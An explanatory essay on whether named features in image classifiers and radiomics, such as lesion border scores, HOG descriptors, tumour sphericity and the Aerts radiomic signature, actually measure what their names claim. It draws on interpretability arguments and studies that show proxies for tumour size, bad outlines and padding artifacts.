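# Do the features in an image classifier measure what their designers think they measure?

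## What a feature is and what its name claims

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a category. For example, it might take a photograph of a mole and return "benign" or "malignant". Before it returns a category, the program computes features, such as how ragged the mole's edge is or how many colours it contains. A feature is a number, or a small set of numbers, that the program computes from an image and passes on to a later stage.

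Designers give features names, and people then reason from the names. A doctor who sees a high score for "border irregularity" beside the verdict "malignant" will assume that the mole has a ragged edge and that the edge had something to do with the verdict. Either assumption may be wrong, even if the classifier's verdicts are mostly right. The class label is the correct answer for an image, here "benign" or "malignant", and a biopsy can usually settle it. The feature name is what people call one of the numbers the classifier computes to reach its verdict, and often nobody has an independent record of what that number should have been. The feature's target property is what the name refers to, in this case how ragged the mole's edge actually is.

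### From the photograph to the verdict

Skin lesions are a good example because the feature names came from dermatologists, who did not have computers in mind. The ABCD criteria are asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variegation and a diameter above 6 millimetres. They became popular in the mid-1980s, and *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma* quotes Darrel Rigel, one of the team behind them, describing "a mnemonic as easy as ABC" for lay people and health workers. Someone who has learned the criteria knows what to look for, but they contain no formula for asymmetry or border irregularity, so anyone who wants a computer to apply them has to invent one.

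Computer-aided systems for diagnosing melanoma typically preprocess the image, outline the lesion, extract features and classify the lesion, according to the survey *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images*. In *Extraction of specific parameters for skin tumour classification*, Messadi, Bessaid and Taleb-Ahmed (2009) built a complete system of this kind with about 180 images from a hospital in Tlemcen, Algeria. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Skin Lesion Classification, ABCDE Feature Quantification*, Kotla, Rajasekaran and Rana (2025) trained a much larger network on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 lesion photographs.

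Preprocessing cleans the picture. Kotla and colleagues shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels, filter out hairs and adjust the colours. The Tlemcen system removes thin hairs by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and uses a program called DullRazor to remove thick ones. DullRazor also tends to blur the network of pigment inside the lesion, so some of the evidence is lost before any features are measured.

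Next the program outlines the lesion. The Tlemcen system finds the places where brightness changes sharply, fills the holes, removes small fragments and anything that touches the edge of the picture, and keeps the largest remaining region. The result is a mask, an image with ones inside the lesion and zeros outside. Shape features come from the mask, so a bad outline gives a bad asymmetry score however good the formula. In *ENHANCE (ENriching Health data by ANnotations of Crowd and Experts)*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2021) computed asymmetry, border and colour scores for about 2,000 public images, using the masks that came with them. Some masks followed the lesion precisely, but others sat loosely around it or had clipped boundaries.

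Then come the features. For asymmetry, a program can fold the mask over its long axis and its short axis and count the pixels that land on one another. For the border, Messadi and colleagues use, among other things, a quantity called compactness:

C = p² / (4πa)

In this formula, p is the perimeter of the mask and a is its area, both counted in pixels. C is 1 for a perfect circle and higher for any other shape. One lesion in the paper has a perimeter of 285 and an area of 5,946, so its C is 1.09, which is close to round. For colour, the program sorts the lesion's pixels into clusters of similar shade. For diameter, it measures the distance across the mask.

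The last stage is the classifier itself. In the Tlemcen system, this is a small neural network trained using images with known diagnoses. It receives only six numbers, not the photograph, and outputs a diagnosis.

One name can cover very different recipes. The border score of Raumanns and colleagues has nothing to do with compactness: their program measures the distance from the lesion's border to the edge of the image, smooths the resulting curve and counts its turning points. Kotla and colleagues combine a shape score with a sharpness score:

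B = 0.5 · B_shape + 0.5 · (1 − B_grad)

B_grad is high where the edge is sharp, so a blurred border raises B even when the outline is smooth. Ali, Li and O'Shea (2020) compute only asymmetry of shape in *Towards the automatic detection of skin lesion shape asymmetry, color variegation*, and point out that dermatologists also use the term for asymmetry of colour and structure. *Segmentation and ABCD rule extraction for skin tumors classification* (2021) uses D for "diversity" in its computed features, although it gives the dermatologists' D as diameter.

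### Taking the names away

Suppose someone replaced every feature name in the Tlemcen system's source code with a random one, so that compactness became K17 and diameter became ZEBRA everywhere they occur. The program would return the same verdict on every image, because the network multiplies and adds the six numbers in the order in which they arrive, without using their names.

A feature can be given the wrong name by accident. In their appendix, Raumanns and colleagues describe an asymmetry score that is the share of the mask overlapping its own mirror image, averaged over the two axes. Taken literally, that measures symmetry, and a perfectly symmetrical lesion would get the highest score. A classifier would be just as accurate, because training would give the score a weight of the opposite sign. But a person who read "asymmetry: 0.95" on a screen would wrongly conclude that the lesion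 was very asymmetrical.

John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) uses this observation to argue against the common belief that models made of logic or probabilities are easy to understand while neural networks are opaque. Wentworth's example is a textbook causal diagram that looks transparent. In it, the season affects both the rain and the use of the sprinkler, either of them can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics does not depend on these words. The same diagram could describe somebody's sleep, with season affecting room temperature and exercise, these affecting sleep quality, and sleep quality affecting the next day's work. If random strings replaced the labels, the model would have the same content, but a reader could no longer tell what it is about.

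To understand such a model without its labels, researchers would have to work out what its parts correspond to in the world. In a neural network, they might succeed by finding a neuron (one of the network's internal numbers, and so a possible feature) that responds reliably and specifically to trees. In the causal diagram, they would have to work out what a node corresponds to while ignoring its label. Wentworth holds that these are the same problem and that researchers are no better at one than at the other, so a node labelled "tree" is as hard to check as an unlabelled neuron. Wentworth even suggests that it may be lucky that neural networks are becoming the dominant approach, since unlabelled nodes at least make it obvious how little anybody knows about them.

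The complaint is much older than deep learning. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is, "until proven innocent", begging the question, and will mislead many people, especially the researcher. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the passage and applies the same criticism to the names of tests. A high score on a dataset with "reading comprehension" in its title leads to headlines claiming that computers read better than people, although the dataset covers only a narrow version of the skill.

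McDermott's remedy also works as a test for the lesion classifier. We can rename the border score G0034 and ask what would persuade a sceptic that it has anything to do with ragged edges.

### How far the argument reaches

In a review under Wentworth's post, Steven Byrnes accepted the point but objected to the title. He argued that a method solving a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000. But if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice and the comparison hardly matters. By this standard, a classifier with six inputs is relatively easy to interpret, because someone could vary each input in turn and see how the verdict changes.

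That is true, but it answers only part of the worry. Another participant in the discussion said that people use "interpretability" to mean both how a model's parts combine to produce its output and who or what ensures that the features' names match what they measure. Small size helps a lot with the first but little with the second. A person can follow every step from six numbers to the model's output without knowing whether the number called "border" measures raggedness.

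A third commenter gave a better reply, noting that "season" in a causal model may come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. Such variables get their meaning from sources that people already understand and can check separately. Some lesion features have such a source too. Messadi and colleagues describe images from a camera with a fixed 20-times lens, on which each pixel covers 25 by 33 micrometres of skin. Six millimetres is then 240 pixels in one direction and about 182 in the other, and anyone can convert a pixel count into a length. No comparable instrument measures border irregularity, and the only justification for the name is that a formula seemed reasonable to the person who wrote it. Wentworth's argument therefore seems too strong for the diameter in Tlemcen and about right for the border.

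A variable can also keep its name after it stops representing what it was named for. Wentworth noted in the same discussion that this happens in ordinary programs and causes many common bugs, but that the problem is much worse in trained systems of the same size. Kotla and colleagues' diameter score is an example. It is the width of the lesion in pixels divided by a constant, p_6mm, and capped at 1. They define p_6mm as the approximate length of 6 millimetres in pixels. But the HAM10000 photographs come from different devices at different magnifications, with no record of how many millimetres a pixel covers, so they chose the value that puts the largest 5% of lesions close to 1. The score therefore ranks lesions by how many pixels they span. The paper states that the values are relative, but someone who saw p_6mm only in the code would have no reason to doubt that it represented 6 millimetres.

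### Three claims in one name

To say that a feature measures a property is to make three claims, which need different evidence. The first, tracking, is that the feature's value rises and falls with the property over a stated set of images. The second, specificity, is that the value doesn't change when the property stays the same and other things vary, such as the lighting or the zoom. The third, use, is that the classifier's output depends on the feature because of the property.

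Neuroscientists need much the same distinctions when they say that some activity in the brain represents a face or a direction of motion. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, write s for the property and r for the response, and measure the relation between them with information theory. The entropy H(s) is the amount of uncertainty about s. The mutual information I(s;r) is the amount by which knowing r reduces that uncertainty. Then

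sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

Sensitivity, which corresponds roughly to tracking, equals 1 when we can infer s from r without error. Specificity equals 1 when nothing except s makes r vary.

An invented example shows how sensitivity and specificity can differ. Half of a set of lesions have a ragged border and half a smooth one, and a bright lamp lit half of each group. A border score gives 0 or 1 to smooth lesions and 2 or 3 to ragged ones, with the higher number in each pair going to lesions under the bright lamp. The border has one bit of uncertainty and the score has two, and they share one bit. Sensitivity is 1, since the score always determines whether the border is ragged. Specificity is only one half, because the other half of the variation in the score comes from the lamp. Pohl and colleagues also define invariance to a particular disturbance n as 1 − I(n;r|s)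 / H(r|s), where the bar means "once s is known". For the lamp, invariance is zero. Specificity here differs from "specificity" in medicine, which is the true-negative rate, the share of healthy cases that a test correctly clears.

Their counterpart of use, functionality, has no such formula. Use is causal, and two quantities can share information without either one affecting the other. The best evidence of use comes from changing r directly and observing the effects.

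Each claim can fail almost on its own:

- Tracking fails when a diameter score has a ceiling of 1 and every lesion in the set lies above it: the score no longer moves with diameter, although nothing else moves it either and the classifier correctly treats 1 as "large".
- Specificity fails when a diameter in pixels rises with the width of the lesion, and the classifier relies on it for that reason, but the number also rises when the doctor holds the camera closer.
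- Use fails when somebody measures the diameter exactly with a ruler and the classifier gives the number a weight of zero.

A failure of use is easy to overlook because the number on the screen is correct. The network of Kotla and colleagues first converts the picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. One branch turns that list into a diagnosis, and a separate branch turns it into scores for A, B, C and D. The network doesn't use the scores to make the diagnosis. Because both branches use the same list, they may well have something in common, but the design does not guarantee it. The paper nevertheless suggests that clinicians use the scores to interpret why the model reached its decision. *Use and usability* (2026) states the general principle for brains that information held in one area has no role in behaviour if it never reaches the rest of the system. The word "because" in the definition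 of use also matters. If doctors had photographed melanomas from closer up than harmless moles, a classifier might rely heavily on the diameter in pixels, and its output would then depend on the feature for a reason that has little to do with actual diameter.

All three claims hold or fail relative to a set of images. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with apples. In a variety whose red apples are ripe and whose green ones are not, a response to colour looks the same as a response to ripeness. Telling the two apart requires a variety that can be ripe while still green. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) adds that such criteria can be met to different degrees, so it makes sense to ask how well a feature tracks its property, and on which images. For example, width in pixels measures diameter well in photographs from one fixed lens but poorly in HAM10000, even though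 the code is the same.

The commenters under Wentworth's post discussed this question using the example of a detector that finds trees by looking for green pixels. One of them called it interpretable, since anybody can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth replied that the interpretation "tree detector" is wrong. The commenter answered that every system is suited to a certain range of inputs, and that a detector that works only in daylight is still usable. They agreed about what the detector does, but the name left out which pictures it was claimed to work on.

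Psychologists have long had terms for judging how well a number measures a property that nobody can observe directly, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought them into machine learning. A measure is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A program passes the simplest test of reliability automatically, because the same file always gives the same score. A second photograph of the same mole is a more demanding test. Evidence for validity is convergent when the measure agrees with other measures of the same property, and discriminant when it is distinct from measures of different properties. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) traces these two kinds of evidence to Campbell and Fiske in 1959, and treats a high correlation between supposedly different measures as a sign of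 contamination.

The border score of Kotla and colleagues looks doubtful by the discriminant test because the network's scores for border and diameter correlate at 0.78. They attribute this to larger lesions being more likely to have irregular borders, which may be true, but a border score that partly measured size would produce the same correlation. As for convergent evidence, Raumanns and colleagues compared their computed scores with ratings by students and by paid online workers. The three sources agreed weakly on colour and showed no correlation on border. Since none of the raters were experts, we can't tell from that result alone whether the formula or the raters failed to detect irregular borders.

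## When the property is hard to compute from pixels

A border score can go wrong before anyone chooses a formula for raggedness, because the pixels may not settle where the border is. To a good approximation, the brightness of a pixel is the share of light that the surface reflects, multiplied by the amount of light that falls on it:

brightness = reflectance × illumination

A surface that reflects half the light from a lamp of strength 100 has a brightness of 50, and so does a surface that reflects all the light from a lamp of strength 50. A program that receives only the brightness can't recover the reflectance and the lamp strength, because infinitely many pairs have the same product.

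Edge detectors have the same problem. An edge detector subtracts the brightness of one pixel from that of its neighbour and marks an edge where the difference is large. If the brightness drops from 100 to 50, the material may have changed from white to grey, or a shadow may lie across a white surface. *Color improves edge classification in human vision* lists six main causes of edges in natural scenes: one object in front of another, a change in reflectance, a change in texture, shading, a cast shadow and a highlight. The last three are changes in the light. If a designer names the detector's output "object boundary", the name describes only the first of the six causes.

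Two pixels can't distinguish a shadow edge from a surface boundary, but a larger patch contains some clues. In *Distinguishing shadows from surface boundaries using local achromatic cues*, DiMattina, Burnham and colleagues (2022) trained programs to tell the two apart in grey patches of 40 by 40 pixels, cut from photographs in which people had marked both kinds of edge by hand. Using only two measures of contrast, a program got nearly 70% right on new photographs. Shadow edges had a higher median contrast (0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.3 for boundaries), although the strongest and faintest edges were more likely to be boundaries. A bank of filters of different widths and directions reached nearly 80%, partly because shadows often have blurred edges. A small neural network that was also sensitive to differences in texture did slightly better. So designers can improve a lot on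 a raw edge detector, but even the best human observers got only about 80% right from these small grey patches.

### Histograms of oriented gradients

Before neural networks took over the job of learning features, the most popular features for finding objects in photographs were histograms of oriented gradients, or HOG. A program computes them in four steps:

1. **Gradients.** For each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right one, and the brightness of the neighbour above from that of the one below. If the differences are 60 and 80, the gradient has a strength of √(60² + 80²) = 100 and an angle of about 53 degrees.
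2. **Cells.** The program divides the image into small squares, usually 8 by 8 pixels.
3. **Orientation bins.** Each cell gets a histogram of angles, usually with nine bins of 20 degrees. In the simplest version, the pixel above adds its strength of 100 to the bin for 40 to 60 degrees. Opposite directions share a bin, so a step from dark to light counts the same as a step from light to dark.
4. **Block normalisation.** The program groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 by 2. It then divides the 36 numbers in each block, written together as v, by √(‖v‖² + ε²), which is their overall size plus a small constant that prevents division by zero.

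A window of 64 by 128 pixels, a common size for detecting pedestrians, gives 7 × 15 blocks and therefore 3,780 numbers.

The fourth step deals with part of the brightness problem. Halving the light reduces the differences of 60 and 80 to 30 and 40, but the angle stays the same and the division cancels the loss of strength. Designers therefore took HOG to describe an object's shape whatever the lighting. But the division only cancels a change in light that is even across the block. A shadow that ends inside the block produces gradients that go into the same bins as those of a real boundary.

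The steps also discard colour, overall brightness, the exact position of an edge within its cell and which side of the edge was lighter. Many different pictures therefore have the same HOG. In *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*, Tatu, Lauze and colleagues asked how large such a set of pictures is and whether all the pictures in it show the same kind of object. The feature's name is literally accurate, since the numbers are histograms of oriented gradients, but people run into trouble when they read the numbers as "the outline of the object".

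### Rebuilding pictures from HOG

Because so many pictures share one HOG, nobody can run the calculation backwards exactly. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, looked instead for a plausible picture whose HOG comes close to a given one. If f(x) is the HOG of a picture x, and y is the HOG they start from, they want the x that minimises

‖f(x) − y‖²

In *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012) first tried adjusting the pixels directly, but this worked poorly, probably because the search often got stuck. Their best method uses two matched dictionaries. A program learns roughly a thousand picture fragments, each paired with a HOG fragment, from about a million image patches. To invert a new HOG, y, it finds a few HOG fragments that add up to it, so that y ≈ Vα, where V holds the HOG fragments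 and α is how much of each to use. It then combines the matching picture fragments, U, in the same proportions to get the image, x = Uα. This takes about two seconds on a desktop computer.

The result is partly a guess based on what photographs usually look like. HOG does not encode colour, but when the group trained the dictionaries in colour, the method often coloured grass and sky correctly, and gave man-made objects arbitrary colours.

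They then used the method to examine the mistakes of the deformable parts model, a well-known object detector built on HOG. The detector had mistaken a patch of sea water for a car, buses for chairs and cherries for people, all with high scores. These errors are hard to explain from the photographs, but the pictures rebuilt from HOG do look like a car, chairs and people. One possible explanation comes from a photograph of a man in a dark room. In the version rebuilt from HOG, a wall, a lamp post and a chair appear behind him, because normalisation had amplified edges too faint for the eye to see.

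Vondrick and colleagues concluded that "the features are to blame". If a patch of sea and a real car have nearly the same HOG, a classifier that receives only HOG has very little information to separate them, and more training images won't add any. The argument is a bit weaker than it looks, because two pictures rebuilt from HOG can resemble each other while their HOG values differ in a way that a better classifier could exploit. It is also based on a selection of the top false alarms, and detectors make other kinds of error too.

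The experiments with people give a better idea of how much HOG leaves out. Vondrick and colleagues took 2,000 image windows, each containing an object from one of 20 categories, and asked online workers to name the category from either a rebuilt picture or the standard diagram of HOG, which draws small strokes for the edge directions in each cell. The workers got 38.3% right with the best rebuilding method and 19.1% with the diagram, where guessing would give 5%. Doctoral students in computer vision got only 23.3% right with the diagram. With the best method, workers recognised 68% of television monitors and 68% of people, but only 20% of cats and 9% of potted plants. The categories that were easy for people also tended to be easy for HOG-based detectors, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

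In a second experiment, people classified the rebuilt pictures in place of the detector. For each of several categories, the group collected about 5,000 windows that the deformable parts model had scored highly, about a fifth of them correct, and 25 people judged each rebuilt picture. People tied with the detector on cars, did slightly better on chairs, and did slightly worse on people, perhaps because humans tend to see human figures in abstract drawings. The most room for improvement was in detecting cats. Better learning could therefore still have improved detection with HOG, but there seemed to be little left to gain for cars. When the group showed people the original photographs of the chair windows, their accuracy was nearly perfect.

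The gap between the two chair results probably overstates how much HOG discards. A much slower method, which ran for days, recovered finer detail from the same HOG values, so the people judging the rebuilt pictures did not see everything HOG keeps. The windows were also the ones the detector scored highest, which makes them an unusually confusing set. Still, the drop from nearly perfect to roughly the detector's level is large, and the judges were people who know what a chair is.

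### Features that inherit a bad outline

Shape features, unlike HOG, need an outline of the object, and they measure whatever that outline contains. In the skin lesion images of Raumanns and colleagues, some masks were loose but still contained the lesion. In a medical scan, the outline may also include a second object.

Sphericity, a common shape feature for tumours, is

sphericity = (36πV²)^(1/3) / A

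where V is the volume inside the outline and A is its surface area. The numerator is the surface area of a ball with volume V. For a ball of radius r, V is 4πr³/3, the numerator comes to 4πr², and so does A, which makes the sphericity exactly 1. Every other shape needs more surface to enclose the same volume and scores lower.

Suppose a tumour is a perfect ball, and the outline also includes a lymph node of the same size and shape next to it. The volume and surface area both double, but the numerator grows only by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. The sphericity therefore falls to 1.59 / 2, or about 0.79, even though the tumour's shape hasn't changed. If the node is half as wide as the tumour, the sphericity is about 0.87.

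The name can make this worse. *Tumour surface regularity predicts survival and benefit from gross total resection* applies the same formula to brain tumours and presents the result as "surface regularity". But the two balls that score 0.79 have perfectly regular surfaces, and so does a smooth ellipsoid twice as long as it is wide, which scores about 0.93.

Tumour shape in lung cancer is a real example. Before radiotherapy, doctors use a CT scan to outline the gross tumour volume, the visible cancer they intend to irradiate. If the cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes, a single outline may include them. Such an outline is suitable for aiming the radiation but not for measuring the tumour's shape. Davey and McWilliam (2018) reported that *Tumour sphericity is an independent predictor for overall survival*, as their title states. Davey, Van Herk and colleagues (2019) largely reversed that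 conclusion in *Tumour shape features are not the prognostic factors they appear to be*.

Among 487 patients, sphericity predicted survival on its own, but the relation was no longer significant once the analysis included known clinical factors. Sphericity correlated with several of these factors, including disease stage and tumour volume (many texture features are also proxies for size). Among the 300 patients whose lymph nodes were free of cancer, sphericity did not significantly predict survival even on its own. Its mean was 0.648 in this group, compared with 0.620 where outlines could include nodes.

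*Is tumour sphericity an important prognostic factor in patients with lung cancer?* (2020) gives the fuller analysis, with 457 patients. The hazard ratio for sphericity alone was 0.13, so patients with rounder tumours died at a much lower rate. With the clinical factors included, the ratio was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 4.31, which is compatible with a strong benefit, no effect or considerable harm. Among the 290 patients without affected nodes, sphericity alone gave a p-value of 0.072, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

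Davey and colleagues are right that nodes contaminate the measurement, but they don't explain everything. The difference between 0.648 and 0.620 is small, and tumours without affected nodes are already far from round. The smaller group also makes any real effect harder to detect, so 0.072 is poor evidence that there is none. The two analyses do undermine the inference from low sphericity to an irregular tumour, since a patient can get a low score because the cancer has spread.

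### Neighbours that are not equally far apart

Even with a perfect outline, a feature can be miscalculated. A CT or MRI scan consists of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. Voxels are often longer in one direction because the slices are thicker than the spacing between points within each slice. Yet texture features typically count neighbours by their position in the array, as if every step from one voxel to the next covered the same distance.

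One family of texture features counts runs, which are unbroken rows of voxels with the same shade of grey. If voxels measure 1 millimetre within the slice and 3 millimetres across slices, a uniform streak 6 millimetres long gives a run of 6 when it lies within a slice and a run of 2 when it crosses the slices. A person who reads long runs as "coarse texture" would then find the same tissue coarser or finer depending on how the patient lay in the scanner. The diameter score of Kotla and colleagues had a similar fault, but in that case nobody knew the scale, whereas here the scan file records the scale and the calculation doesn't use it.

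Radiomics computes many shape, intensity and texture features from an outlined region of a medical scan, and PyRadiomics is a widely used program for it. In *Physically Aware Radiomics Without Interpolation* (2026), Corral Fontecha, Miranda Bautista and colleagues modified PyRadiomics so that its texture features take real distances into account. They compared 196 features before and after the change, on 685 lung nodules in CT scans and 209 breast tumours in MRI scans. Most features changed little. In CT, 141 of the 196 had an agreement of at least 0.90, on a scale where 1 means identical values. The other 55 were mostly features that count runs or connected zones of one shade, or similar neighbours around a voxel. Shape features such as sphericity already account for real distances because PyRadiomics computes them in millimetres.

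The usual remedy is to resample the scan into 1-millimetre cubes, calculating new voxels by blending the old ones. This corrects the distances but also smooths the image. Resampling changed the features more than correcting the distances alone did. In CT, the median agreement with the original values was 0.946 after resampling and 0.998 after the distance correction. Resampling may therefore introduce a larger error than the one it fixes.

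The group also tested false spacing by overwriting the recorded values so that every voxel was listed as a 1-millimetre cube. In CT, classifiers built on a shared set of features performed identically with the original calculation, the corrected one and the false spacing. For logistic regression, all three gave an area under the curve of 0.763 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The shared set contained only two features, so this is a narrow test, but nobody could have told from the score that the spacing was wrong. In MRI, the choice affected performance, though no version was consistently best.

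### Padding and strides in neural networks

The arithmetic inside a neural network can also introduce errors into the features it learns. A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, often 3 by 3, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. The sums form a feature map, which the next layer treats like an image. At the edge of the image, part of the grid extends past the last pixels. Most networks fill this gap with zeros, which is called zero padding, and the later layers process the zeros as though they were part of the scene.

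Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, came across the consequences in a traffic light detector, which found a small but clearly visible light in one video frame and missed it in the next, although the car had hardly moved. To find out why, they gave the network an image of all zeros. Every feature map should then be flat, and the first one was. But the first layer adds constants to its output, so the inside of its map was no longer zero, while the padding around it still was. The second map therefore had a rim one pixel wide. The rim thickened from layer to layer, and from about the eighth layer, lines spread inwards from it.

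One of these lines made the detector more likely to classify anything in a band near the top of the image as background. A traffic light in the band scored 7%. When the researchers shifted the picture up or down, the same light got a high score again. The label "traffic light here" would therefore have described the detector's score correctly over most of the image, but not in that band. The group retrained the network with mirror padding, which fills the gap with reflected values instead of zeros. Average precision, a combined measure of missed lights and false alarms, rose from 49.58% to 57%.

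Strides cause a second problem. A network shrinks a feature map by moving the grid two pixels at a time. Suppose a row has four pixels, a, b, c and d, with a zero added at each end. A grid three pixels wide covers 0ab and bcd, and never reaches the zero on the right. With a fifth pixel, e, it covers 0ab, bcd and de0, so it reaches both zeros. The standard input for many image classifiers is 224 pixels wide, a width that stays even through several halvings. In common designs, the grid therefore covers the zeros on the left and top at every shrinking step, but never those on the right and bottom.

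The learned weights adapt to the size of the input. Alsallakh and colleagues found lopsided average filters in networks trained at 224 pixels, and the lopsidedness largely disappeared at 225. The extra row and column contained no new information, yet all five retrained networks became more accurate, by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Someone who named a lopsided filter after a pattern in the world would have mistaken an effect of the input size for that pattern.

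This kind of error is easy to look for. In *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend feeding a network blank or random images and averaging the feature maps in each layer. Any structure that remains can't have come from a scene. They add that a lopsided filter may have a harmless cause, such as the many vertical strokes in a set of handwritten digits.

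Newer designs have a similar fault. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite images, describes visible seams where a program processes a large image in square patches and joins the results. With a convolutional network, mapmakers can process a wider patch and crop the unreliable margin. In a vision transformer with global attention, every output depends on the whole patch, so cropping even a wide margin doesn't fully remove the seams.

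## When a feature tracks something correlated with its name

Even when a program calculates a feature correctly from a perfect outline, the number can measure something other than the property it is named after. This happens when two properties are correlated in the available images. For example, patients with larger tumours tend to die sooner, so any number that rises with tumour size will help predict survival. Researchers who have named that number after brightness or texture may conclude that brightness or texture predicts survival. In that case size is a proxy, a quantity that correlates with the target property in some data and stands in for it.

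### Tumour volume under other names

Energy is a standard intensity feature in radiomics. The program squares the intensity of every voxel inside the tumour's outline and adds up the results:

energy = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²

A tumour's energy is the sum of its squared voxel intensities. If a tumour has 1,000 voxels, each with an intensity of 50, its energy is 2.5 million. A tumour of identical tissue and twice the volume has 2,000 such voxels and an energy of 5 million. The first tumour's energy would also double if the scanner used slices half as thick. An average such as √(energy / N), where N is the number of voxels, is 50 in all three cases. But a doctor who finds "energy" listed among the intensity features will probably think of the tumour's brightness, not its size.

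Energy was one of the four features in a radiomic signature that Hugo Aerts and colleagues published in 2014. A radiomic signature is a small set of features with fixed weights that together give a risk score. More than a thousand papers had cited this one by the time Putz and Fietkau (2021), in *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*, explained what had gone wrong with it. The Aerts group computed 440 features from CT scans and picked one from each of four families. Energy represented intensity, and compactness represented shape. (This compactness is highest for a ball, whereas the one in the Tlemcen mole classifier is lowest for a circle.) The texture feature was grey level non-uniformity, and the fourth was the same quantity calculated after a wavelet filter, which separates fine detail from coarse.

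Grey level non-uniformity is one of the texture features that count runs of a single shade. If r_g is the number of runs in shade g and R is the total number of runs, then

non-uniformity = (r₁² + r₂² + …) / R

Non-uniformity is meant to be high when a few shades account for most of the runs. Suppose a tumour has 100 runs, split equally among four shades. Its non-uniformity is 4 × 25² / 100 = 25. If all 100 runs had the same shade, the value would be 100² / 100 = 100. But a tumour with 400 runs, also split equally among four shades, gets 4 × 100² / 400 = 100. So the value doesn't distinguish a small tumour dominated by one shade from a large one with an even mixture. Dividing by the number of runs a second time would fix this, giving 0.25 for both even mixtures and 1 for the single shade.

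To turn the four features into a risk score, the Aerts group used a Cox model, the standard method for survival data. It multiplies a baseline death rate by

exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄)

where the f's are the features and the w's are weights, fitted in this case to 422 patients with lung cancer. The weights themselves are a poor guide to what matters. bhklab's *Usage Guide*, written for software that tests such signatures, lists a version with a weight of −16.5 for compactness and 0.0000495 for non-uniformity. That looks as if compactness decides everything. But compactness in this definition can't exceed about 0.053, while non-uniformity has no upper limit. Halving the compactness of a perfect ball raises the predicted death rate by about 55%, and adding 10,000 to the non-uniformity raises it by 64%.

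Researchers usually judge a survival model by its concordance index, which is the fraction of patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died first. They count only pairs where they know who died first. Say four patients died after 5, 10, 20 and 40 months, and their risk scores were 9, 4, 6 and 1. The model misorders only the middle two patients, so it gets five of the six pairs right and the index is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A patient last seen alive at 12 months can be compared with the patients who died before then, but not with the one who died at 20 months.

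The Aerts signature scored between 0.65 and 0.69 on three groups of patients outside the training data, two of which had head and neck cancer instead of lung cancer. Later studies confirmed it on three more groups, including one of 293 patients in Germany. Because it worked across hospitals, scanner models and types of cancer, many people thought radiomics was ready to move towards the clinic.

Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, refitted the signature, and their model reached a concordance index of 0.64 on patients with head and neck cancer. They then randomly rearranged the voxels and computed the features again. Putz and Fietkau specify that the rearrangement covered all the voxels of the CT scan, while the tumour outlines stayed where they were. This destroyed any texture, but the index was still 0.64 for head and neck cancer,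 and it was 0.60 for lung cancer. Tumour volume alone also scored 0.64.

In a scrambled scan, the voxels inside the outline are a random sample of the whole scan, including air, bone and the table. If there are N voxels inside the outline and m is the average squared intensity of the scan, the energy is close to N × m, which is a voxel count multiplied by a number unrelated to the tumour. Non-uniformity similarly grows with the number of runs, whatever their shades. Compactness depends only on the outline, so scrambling doesn't affect it.

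In the original scans, three of the four features had rank correlations with volume of between 0.76 and 0.99, where 1 means that both quantities rank the patients identically. The correlation for non-uniformity was 0.97 in one dataset and 0.99 in the other, and for its filtered version it was 0.99 in both. Because the concordance index also depends only on the order of the patients, a feature with a correlation of 0.99 predicts survival almost exactly as well as volume does. When Welch and colleagues normalised the features for volume, both the correlations and the features' ability to predict survival dropped. The texture features also nearly duplicated each other.

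The features the Aerts group selected from 440 candidates included three that track tumour volume. The group had looked for features that predicted survival and also stayed stable when someone scanned the patient again or another doctor drew the tumour's outline. A tumour's volume hardly changes between two scans taken close together, so features that track volume do well on such a test, while more delicate texture measurements drop out. Welch and colleagues suspect that this is what happened. Screening for reliability, which one might hope would improve validity, probably made it worse here.

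Welch and colleagues concluded that the signature was a surrogate for tumour volume and that intensity and texture were irrelevant to its predictions. Putz and Fietkau think this goes a little too far. The Aerts team had compared its signature with volume, and adding the signature to volume raised the concordance index from 0.63 to 0.65, from 0.68 to 0.69 and from 0.65 to 0.68 in the three outside groups. These gains were statistically significant, though small. The Welch and Aerts teams also used different software to compute the features and studied different head and neck patients. Compactness could account for some of the gain, since it correlated only weakly with volume (−0.38) and predicted survival independently of it. But a low compactness value need not mean an irregular tumour, because lymph nodes inside the outline can lower it, just as they can lower sphericity.

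### What a scrambled image can reveal

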